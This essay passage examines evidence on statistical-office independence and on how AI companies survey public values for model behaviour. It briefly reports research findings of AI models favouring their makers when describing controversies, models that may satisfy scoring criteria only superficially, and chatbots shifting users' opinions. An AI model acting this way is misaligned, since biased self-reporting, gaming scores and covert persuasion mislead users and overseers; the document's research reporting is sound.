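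| African countries where official GDP looked | Country-years | Change in the gap for one standard deviation more independence |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 110 | 0.04 standard deviations larger |
| Too low | 51 | 0.09 standard deviations smaller |

Neither result is statistically different from zero. But when Briviba and colleagues instead measured light as a country's total relative to its area, more independence was associated with a gap 0.43 standard deviations smaller (standard error 0.11) in the countries that seemed to under-report. That result is clearly significant and doesn't fit well with their conclusion that independence has no effect.

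A bigger weakness is that most of the gap can't be manipulation. At the extremes, official GDP was about 20 times the level predicted from the lights, or about a thirtieth of it. No government exaggerates its economy twentyfold, so gaps this large must come mainly from differences in exchange rates, industries and street lighting, which would hide an exaggeration of 5%. Martinez's method is less exposed to this problem because it compares growth, and a country's lighting habits change slowly. The method behind the African result would probably miss any benefit of independence, so the result doesn't show that independence is useless.

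Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. *The Usefulness of ONS Statistics*, a CfM-NIESR survey of 18 economists in September 2026, asked how far they could rely on different ONS figures for economic policy. About three-fifths had high confidence in consumer prices, while half had low or very low confidence in the labour market figures. Eighteen opinions don't measure error, but both sets of figures come from the same office with the same legal protection. The difference in confidence comes from how many people answer the Labour Force Survey.

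### EU budget figures

EU governments have an obvious reason to report small deficits, because EU rules set limits on them. Some researchers have looked for invented numbers using Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many large collections of figures. A first digit *d* should appear with frequency

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30% of the figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make numbers up tend to use the digits more evenly. In 2011 Rauch and colleagues applied this test to economic data that EU governments had reported to Eurostat, and Greece's figures departed furthest from the expected pattern. Briviba and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Greece manipulated its data to meet EU criteria.

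The test correctly pointed to Greece, but the problems with Greece's figures were already widely known. Some country must come last in any ranking, and figures can depart from Benford's law for innocent reasons, such as a change of definition. The test can also miss real fraud. If officials multiply every figure by the same fraction, which is roughly what Cavallo suspects happened to Argentine inflation, the first digits still follow Benford's law.

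Other studies that Briviba and colleagues review found "creative accounting" in many EU countries. Much of this consists of governments rearranging real transactions, which an independent office can't prevent. None of these tests compares independent offices with dependent ones, so they are more useful for deciding which country's books Eurostat should inspect than for deciding how to organise a statistical office.

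### What happened to sterling when early access ended

The study of leaks is more convincing because one rule changed on a known date. Until July 2017, ministers, advisers and officials could see important ONS figures 24 hours before the public. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) reports, from freedom of information requests, that 10 or 11 people had early access to GDP figures between 2006 and 2009, and around 50 had it by 2015.

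Kurov and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone was trading on the figures. They started from the fact that markets react only to the part of a figure that traders did not expect, and they calculated this surprise as

*S* = (*A* − *E*) / *σ*

where *A* is the published figure, *E* is the middle forecast of professional forecasters, and *σ* is the standard deviation of past surprises. If forecasters expect retail sales to rise by 0.2%, ONS reports 0.8%, and *σ* is 0.6 points, the surprise is 1. Good news of this kind usually raises the pound against the dollar. If nobody knows the figure in advance, the pound may move before the release, but it shouldn't keep moving in the direction of a surprise that hasn't happened yet.

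Before July 2017, the pound began reacting to official statistics before their release, while only officials with early access had seen them. Kurov and colleagues tracked the price of sterling futures from 2012 to 2019, at five-minute intervals starting 90 minutes before each release. A one-unit surprise in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22%, with roughly 0.10 percentage points of that coming before the release. Someone with a £10 million position could have made about £10,000 from the early movement. The pound also moved early for consumer prices and industrial production. On average, 42% of the total price change came before the release, most of it in the last half hour. Two private surveys of purchasing managers, which no official saw in advance, also moved the pound, but not before they were released.

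After ONS ended early access, the drift fell by about 94%. The pound's reaction in the five minutes after release grew by 32%, while the total effect of the news stayed much the same. Information that used to reach the market before release now seems to have arrived when ONS published it.

#### Could something else explain it?

Brexit is the most obvious alternative explanation for the changes, but it does not appear to account for the change in the drift. The referendum took place in June 2016, a year before the rule changed, and Kurov and colleagues found no shift in the drift at that point. Market reactions to the private surveys and to US figures fell over the same period, while the reaction to ONS figures rose. This suggests that the stronger reaction at release was not due to markets becoming more sensitive to economic news in general. The comparison is less useful for explaining the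 drift, because the private surveys showed none to begin with.

Some traders may have forecast well using satellite images or sales data that others lacked. An earlier study, *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019), found drift before nine of the 20 US releases that moved markets and could not rule out this explanation. The explanation fits the British case badly, because good forecasters had no reason to stop forecasting in July 2017.

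Publicity is a harder explanation to dismiss. A case study for the REF, the UK's official assessment of university research, describes how Wall Street Journal reporters applied Sancetta's methods to British data. Their articles led to debate in the House of Commons Treasury Committee and at the Financial Conduct Authority, and then to the change of policy. Traders with a source in government may have stopped using it because they feared an investigation. But publicity would mainly have deterred people with something to hide, so this would still mean that figures had been leaking, although the new rule would have done less to stop the leaks.

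The study covers only about 30 releases of each figure after the change, so Kurov and colleagues had to pool the figures to get a clear result. It is also unclear why GDP showed no significant drift, given that around 50 people saw it early. Kurov and colleagues did not identify any leaker, and they describe the results only as suggestive of leaks. Even so, the study is the best available evidence that separating policy users from producers changes something measurable.

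The result has no bearing on accuracy, because an official who leaks the inflation rate doesn't change the figure. It matters most for statistics that move markets.

### How many people in Britain think the figures are free from interference?

Since 2004, UKSA and the bodies that did this before it have had researchers ask the public about official statistics. The latest wave, in late 2023, is *Public Confidence in Official Statistics*, by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen). It asked 2,364 adults in England, Scotland and Wales whether they strongly agreed, tended to agree, tended to disagree or strongly disagreed that "Statistics produced by ONS are free from political interference".

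Of those who gave an opinion, 72% agreed. The share has hardly changed since 2018. Research Live's *Public confidence in official statistics remains high* reports that it was 73% that year and 74% in 2021.

The questionnaire in NatCen's *Appendix A* (2024) defined interference as "successful pressure from politicians" to change a statistic, its release date or its analysis. Somebody who thinks ministers constantly pressure ONS but always fail should therefore agree with the statement. The definition also omits some less visible ways to influence statistics, such as cutting the budget or choosing a more agreeable chief statistician.

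In the survey, 76% thought the census was free from interference, but only 56% thought so of employment figures and 53% of crime figures. ONS produces all three under the same law. People seem more suspicious of the numbers voters use to judge a government. That is reasonable, since governments have more incentive to interfere with those numbers, but respondents weren't asked why they held their views.

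The 72% is probably too high. NatCen excluded people who answered "don't know", and only 21.2% of households took part. People who distrust official statistics may well be less willing to fill in a questionnaire about them, especially one that names the UK Statistics Authority in its first sentence. If only 60% of those who didn't respond believe the figures are free from interference, the formula for the Labour Force Survey's bias gives an error of about 9 points (0.788 × 12), and the true share would be nearer 63%. NatCen weighted its results by age, education and other characteristics, which should remove some but not all of the error.

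The survey is also getting old. Its fieldwork began in October 2023, the month ONS withdrew its employment figures and nearly two years before the Devereux review described what had gone wrong. Robert Chote, then chair of the UK Statistics Authority, welcomed the results in the Authority's *Public confidence in official statistics* but warned that the following year might bring some change.

### Trust in US federal statistics

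More recent US surveys happen to fall before and after McEntarfer's dismissal. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 53% of American adults tended to trust federal statistics in June 2025 and 47% in March 2026. Each poll had about 1,030 respondents and a margin of error of roughly three points, so the real fall could be as small as two points or as large as ten. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in federal statistics went from 27% to 20%.

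The dismissal may not explain all of this decline. Strong confidence in state governments, which had no part in the dismissal, also fell, from 21% to 16%, so Americans may have become gloomier about government in general. The 43-day shutdown, which left a gap in the unemployment series, also came between the two polls.

Strong confidence fell from 33% to 21% among Democrats, yet Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to trust the figures in 2026 (50% and 53%). Independents were the least likely to trust them, at 39%. Opinions about whether agencies' statistics are accurate and whether their staff are honest and professional did not change significantly. People may have become more worried about political interference with the figures without losing trust in the statisticians. However, many respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree" on the questions about accuracy and staff,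 so there may have been few firm opinions to change.

The British and American levels of trust aren't comparable. NatCen found that 85% trusted ONS statistics, but it asked about one named office, offered different answer options and left out people who said they didn't know.

### Does knowing about independence make people trust the figures?

In the British survey, people who trusted ONS statistics could pick up to three reasons from a list. The most common, picked by 63%, was that ONS has no vested interest in the results and does not manipulate them. This suggests that independence matters to people, but it doesn't show that independence created their trust, because people who already trust ONS will naturally agree that it is disinterested when offered that option.

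Among people who distrusted the statistics, the most common complaint was that politicians misrepresent them (49%), and 41% thought the government had an interest in the results or manipulated them. Only 32% of all respondents thought the government presents official statistics honestly. Protecting ONS from ministers would do little to prevent misrepresentation, because it happens after publication. OSR's public corrections address it more directly, though they also remind people how often politicians get figures wrong.

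Few people know OSR well enough for it to be the reason they trust official statistics. NatCen found that 56% had never heard of it, although 94% thought it important for an independent body to keep official statistics free from political interference, which is hard to disagree with. UKSA's announcement of the results made a slightly misleading comparison. It said that 74% knew ONS well or somewhat, against 18% for OSR, but the 74% included people who had only heard of ONS by name. Measured the same way as OSR's 18%, the figure for ONS was about 50%.

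The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statistics for the public good* describes the evidence on what drives trust as "disjointed". The regulator commissioned a review from Holly Rodgers of the University of Warwick, who noted that people who believe politicians are honest tend to trust governments more. The review, as published by the regulator, suggests by analogy that the same could "possibly" hold for the producers of statistics.

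An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could show everyone the same unemployment figure and randomly assign them to three groups. They could tell the first group that the law stops ministers from seeing or changing the figure, have the second read about OSR instead, and tell the third nothing more. Asking all three whether they believe the figure would show whether knowing about the law or the regulator increases trust. It might not, because telling people about safeguards against manipulation may make them think of manipulation.

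### Separating the producer from the regulator

None of the studies above tests whether a separate statistics regulator makes figures more accurate or more trusted. Martinez compared political systems, the African scores measure an office's freedom from its government, and Kurov and colleagues studied what ministers and officials could see. An office could do perfectly on all three counts without anyone outside it assessing its work.

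British history can't easily show whether independence makes statistics better or more trusted. ONS left ministers' control at the same time as a combined body replaced the separate watchdog, so nobody could tell which change had caused any later improvement. The pandemic then disrupted ONS's surveys just as OSR was completing its move away from ONS. A comparison between countries would need several regulators with powers like OSR's, and the European code doesn't require countries to have one. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is closer to a proper test, but it involved factories rather than statistical offices.

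OSR's records may allow a more practical comparison, because OSR shares a legal body with ONS but not with the ministries. Researchers could look for similar faults in statistics from ONS and from the ministries, such as a collapse in survey response, and compare how long OSR took to criticise each one and whether it removed the accreditation. If OSR treated ONS more gently, that would support the case for splitting UKSA. Equal treatment would be harder to interpret, because OSR probably watches ONS's more prominent figures more closely, which could hide some leniency.

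## How do AI companies measure what the public wants from AI?

Some AI companies survey the public about how AI models should behave and what they should value, and then decide what to do with the answers. This public values measurement relies on samples and questionnaires, much as official statistics do. But the results are not official statistics, so no statistics regulator assesses them.

### Why a company would ask

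Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, then train it again to be a useful assistant. For the second step, most companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale explain in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to reward the main model. The comparisons don't record why someone preferred an answer, or how strongly.

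Anthropic developed an alternative called Constitutional AI, which replaces some of these human judgements with written principles. A model compares two answers using a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices guide training.

A behaviour specification is a company's written account of how its AI models should behave. Examples include OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. The *Model Spec* states that OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but that they don't yet fully do so. *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude and gives a similar warning about the results of training.

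OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should provide the plan without insisting on discussing the ethics first. Many people would prefer the opposite rule. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model could not settle such questions, because they depend on values, and that a published rule at least gives people something specific to dispute.

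### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, trained a model on principles from the public. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* said they did this because a small number of developers were setting the values of AI models, and others had little chance to contribute. CIP saw written principles as a direct way for the public to steer a model.

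For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

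The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question.

To choose among the 275, the researchers used an algorithm to divide participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then gave each statement a "group-aware consensus" score,

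*P*₁ × *P*₂

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it. If everyone in one group agrees but only 60% of the other group does, the score is 0.60. The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement with 90% and 80% support would narrowly miss it (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The researchers arrived at this cut-off by taking the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This made the two constitutions easier to compare, and the training more likely to work.

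*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method was meant to prevent that, and it does protect a large group that votes differently from the rest, but it does little to protect a small minority spread across both groups. If 2% of each group rejects a statement that everyone else supports, the score falls only from 1 to 0.96.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it performed about as well as the other in language and maths, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it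 explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. A public vote could therefore change a constitution without anyone knowing whether the model's behaviour had changed as the voters wanted.

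### Public input to Claude's constitution since 2023

The model trained on the public's principles was an experiment, not a product. In March 2024, Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 model card that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

Claude's constitution used to be a fairly short list of principles, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes, so Anthropic could add a popular statement with little rewriting. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a much longer document that explains what values the company wants Claude to have and why. Anthropic could survey people on whether they agree with parts of it, but could hardly assemble the whole document from votes.

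Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers and credit several Claude models as contributors in *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic reports in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it sought comments from people in different fields and traditions, and has since held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One session led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments mid-task. Claude then misbehaved markedly less in several tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause made the difference.

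Consultation of this kind can produce ideas that no opinion poll would, but it doesn't measure what a population wants, because Anthropic chose whom to invite and nobody counted the answers. A Lawfare commentary left open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have meaningful authority to amend it.

### OpenAI's comparison of public views with its Model Spec

OpenAI already had a specification and wanted to know whether people agreed with it. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a survey of over 1,000 people. The survey participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

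OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four answers to each. One answer came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the others to reflect a range of opinions. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices without reading the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of answers, random choices would have matched 50% of the time, so the agreement is substantial, but there is still considerable disagreement.

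The 80% figure also depends on how the ranker interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the document is vague in places, that different models could interpret it differently, and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the ranker. That training might have helped it guess what people liked even where the Model Spec gave no clear answer, which would make the document look more popular than it is.

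Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model each drafted changes to the Model Spec that might close these gaps, and the proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describe three of the outcomes:

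| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more work on safeguards |

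The public thus had the most influence where it wanted OpenAI to explain a rule better. OpenAI defended its caution by saying that participants had judged each answer in isolation, without considering effects such as mass political persuasion. This is a fair point, since someone may like one tailored leaflet but dislike how a million of them would affect an election. But it applies equally to the answers where participants agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant.

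Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec take time to affect its models. The company usually writes the document to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within three months, and training sometimes lags behind. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from various departments approve the final version.

### CoVal, a record of people's reasons

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a second set of data from OpenAI's survey. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could also write and rate their own. Language models helped remove unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

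A model's answer earns points for each criterion it meets, equal to

*r* × *n*^(1/4)

where *r* is the average rating of the criterion and *n* is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10 points, because nobody else saw it. One enthusiast can therefore count for as much as 16 mildly favourable people.

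A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four criteria per prompt, which are meant to be compatible with each other. One prompt comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Its criteria include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These two are hard to reconcile because many people would consider the affirmation an opinion.

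In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare five versions of GPT-5. They present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warn that a model trained to maximise its score might meet the criteria only superficially.

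### Anthropic's interviews and its national survey

Anthropic's more recent exercises are much bigger, but in them Anthropic asks less about how a model should behave. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in December 2025, after Anthropic had tested the interview tool on 1,250 professionals. It asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude also sorted the results into categories before Anthropic's researchers analysed them.

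Anthropic asked people, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%) and help with managing daily life (13.5%). The most common worries were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). These results might help Anthropic choose which products to build, but not whether Claude should write a partisan speech.

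Anthropic acknowledges that its participants already found Claude useful and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. It says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a further study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes how the company uses such research to change Claude's behaviour, but does not link the interviews to any particular change. The company has also used the interviews in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) to illustrate the benefits of AI.

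In the same period, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, including people who don't use AI. YouGov drew respondents from its online panel, and the results are weighted by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. Anthropic (2026) reported that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% worried about job losses. It also found that 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

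The results also show that surveying only AI users can understate the public's worry about job losses. Of the Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The 64% overall figure includes people who were only somewhat worried, because Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale.

The survey asked about hopes, fears and regulation, and Anthropic connected the results to its proposals for government policy. The company plans to repeat the survey regularly, which will show whether opinion is changing. It has not announced a change to Claude's constitution in response to the results.

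Meta has released *Community Alignment*, a dataset of about 200,000 comparisons between model responses in several languages, made by more than 3,000 people. Some of them also explained their choices. Different people judged the same prompts, so a developer can see where they disagree instead of training a model on their average preference.

### Research outside the companies

Academic researchers have used more open-ended questions. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, of the University of Oxford, sorted these answers by the values people mentioned.

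Truthfulness came first, with 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought companies suppressed, so a model could satisfy one group and annoy the other two.

People were more divided on some features. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. Many people also set conditions that a choice between two answers can't record, for instance that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

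The percentages may miss some of what participants wanted. They wrote about 40 words on average, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have thought of something else first. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. When a second person coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A company may know that its users want accurate answers and still be unable to build a model that always gives them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore go too far when they take persistent false answers from AI models as a sign that companies haven't identified what people want.

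Even so, their results help explain why Collective Constitutional AI found so much agreement. Huang and colleagues measured division on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score when 85% agree and 10% disagree. Most people will vote for a statement that AI should be truthful, but their votes don't show what they consider true.

CIP also runs international surveys of its own on AI, called the Global Dialogues.

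### Objections to the samples and questions

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain that the only attempt they could find to make Constitutional AI more participatory was limited to the United States. Huang and colleagues, who ran it, had already acknowledged that their sample was small and not globally representative, and recommended trials in other countries. Anthropic interviewed people in far more countries, but all of them had Claude accounts. Its national survey included non-users, but only in the United States.

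OpenAI's survey was international but required participants to read English. In countries such as Mexico or Japan, people who can do so are often better educated than their neighbours. OpenAI lists this requirement among the survey's limitations. PRISM has the same problem, though it also contains samples that match the British and American censuses.

Excluding people who knew nothing about AI may have affected the 2023 results as well. Huang and colleagues thought the effect would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But a large minority had not, and AI would affect them too.

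The material companies give participants at the start can also influence their answers. Huang and colleagues responded that only the first few voters were likely to see mainly the researchers' statements. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their six ready-made criteria may have anchored people's responses. OpenAI's survey could not detect disagreement with the Model Spec on subjects that its prompts didn't cover.

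### Who controls each step

OpenAI and Anthropic presumably paid for the surveys they ran alone, since they recruited the participants or hired a firm to do so. Some outside research also receives company money, and the academics who built PRISM acknowledge a grant from Meta among their funding.

| Exercise | Chose the questions | Drew the sample | Analysed the answers | Decided what to publish | Decides what to change |
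|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and CIP; participants added statements | PureSpectrum, for Anthropic and CIP | Anthropic and CIP | Anthropic and CIP | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly using its own models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| CoVal | OpenAI; participants added criteria | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly using language models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
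| Interviews with Claude users | Anthropic; Claude chose the follow-ups | Anthropic invited its users, who chose whether to take part | Anthropic, using Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's national survey | Anthropic | YouGov | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Oxford study of PRISM | The academics who built PRISM | The academics who built PRISM | Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Any AI company that chooses to act on it |

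Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic and CIP published the anonymised votes from 2023 and the code they used to build the constitution, and OpenAI released its participants' rankings and criteria. Another researcher could use these data to test which principles a different cut-off or scoring rule would select.

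## Should someone other than AI companies measure public values?

When an AI company surveys the public about how its models should behave, it holds two of the three roles that official statistics systems are designed to separate. It is the policy user, because it writes the behaviour specification and looks better if the public agrees with what it wrote. It is usually also the producer, because it chooses the questions and analyses the answers, even when it hires a firm such as YouGov to collect them. No regulator checks these surveys as OSR checks the Home Office's figures.

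Nobody seems to have used the example of official statistics to argue for changing who measures public values. The case for separation is therefore largely an inference from how governments handle figures such as inflation, though several people have reached similar conclusions from other arguments.

### Who has called for separation?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, wants more than separate measurement. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), he proposed that the public help write the principles that govern AI models. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, written after Anthropic published its long constitution for Claude, he pointed out that about half the ideas in the public's 2023 principles did not overlap with Anthropic's. In his view, Anthropic showed that public input was feasible and then ignored what it had learned. He concluded that public institutions should have the authority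 to decide how AI models behave.

A statistical office measures things and leaves policy decisions to others. In the UK, for example, the ONS measures inflation, while the Bank of England sets interest rates. A similar arrangement for AI would let Anthropic keep writing Claude's constitution while another organization measured what the public thought of it. Companies could accept this more easily than Abiri's proposal, but it would also change less.

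Political scientist Baobao Zhang came closer to this idea. Her team brought together 40 randomly selected US adults to discuss AI by videoconference over eight days. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024), she recommended that two US public funding agencies pay for more such assemblies to keep them "independent of corporate interests". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, suggests a deliberative body "convened by an independent institution rather than any AI lab or government". Someone would still have to appoint and fund that institution.

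Other researchers see a larger role for companies. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should start using democratic processes now, because they know more about their systems than governments do and can act faster than regulators. But they note that an outside organisation often runs such a process, much as a supplier provides an election system, and they want outside watchdogs to monitor what the company does with the result. Their argument against waiting for governments is compatible with separating measurement from the company. No AI company seems to have argued publicly that it should keep the measurement in-house.

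### Do companies gain from a convenient answer?

A company benefits from finding that people agree with its behaviour specification, because it then doesn't have to rewrite the specification or retrain its models, and it can use the finding in an argument with a regulator. OpenAI calculated that people agreed with its reading of the Model Spec about 80% of the time. Official statisticians would want someone else to produce a figure like that, or at least check it.

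But an AI company is less tempted to distort a survey of public values than a government is to distort an inflation figure. Many UK benefits rise each year in line with September's inflation figure, so a lower figure saves the government money. No rule connects such a survey to what a model does, so a company that dislikes a result can ignore it.

A company can also leave the result unpublished. Suppose it runs four surveys, each with an even chance of supporting its current rules. The chance that at least one will support them, giving the company something encouraging to publish, is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, and both have published findings that were awkward for them. But outsiders have no list of the surveys companies have run, so they can't tell which results are missing.

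Bias could also arise unintentionally, because companies use their own models to analyse what people say. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about their makers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, asked about them in 25 ways, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies', but the study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always condemns other companies.

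Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended this. Discussing a scandal also differs from sorting survey answers, so their result doesn't prove that Claude skewed Anthropic's interviews or that OpenAI's ranking model was biased toward the Model Spec. But it is a good reason to have people, or another company's model, repeat a sample of the analysis.

### Can a company's products change the opinions it measures?

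A government that cuts a tax changes prices, and ONS records the change. AI companies may similarly be able to change public opinion through their products, including opinion about how AI should behave.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, published in March 2026, with more than 2,500 people. Participants wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. Those who saw its suggestions, including people who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those with AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

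The effect may last for some time. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them and tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right afterwards and 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

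Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because ratings in that group started close to the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out such a drift, but the sample is small. There is much more evidence for the broader finding that conversations with AI can change opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them weakened the chatbot's effect but did not remove it.

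Researchers in these experiments set out to persuade people or to bias the model, so the results show what a company could do, not what any company has done. But even a modest effect could show up in a survey. Suppose a third of the public uses an assistant that leans one way on some question, and it shifts each user's answer by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. The national average then shifts by 0.15 points, about four times the standard error of a survey of 1,000 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.2.

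If a company's model has shifted public opinion, an independent pollster would record the same shift, so separating measurement from the company wouldn't remove it. An outsider might be more willing to survey people who don't use AI and report whether their views differ. Public approval of a rule is still weak support for it if the company's own model persuaded people to approve, and nobody could fully fix that.

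### Where the comparison with official statistics is weaker

Values have no agreed unit. By contrast, statisticians agree that inflation is a percentage change in prices, even though they disagree about how to measure it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the values everyone might share, such as justice and welfare, are too abstract to determine what an AI model should do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe "truthfulness" and similar words as "empty signifiers" because people mean different things by them.

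This gives the producer of a values survey even more discretion than ONS has over the CPI, so it matters more who the producer is. But an independent producer would have no correct answer to aim for either. Its figure would be one defensible summary among several, so treating it like the inflation rate would be a mistake.

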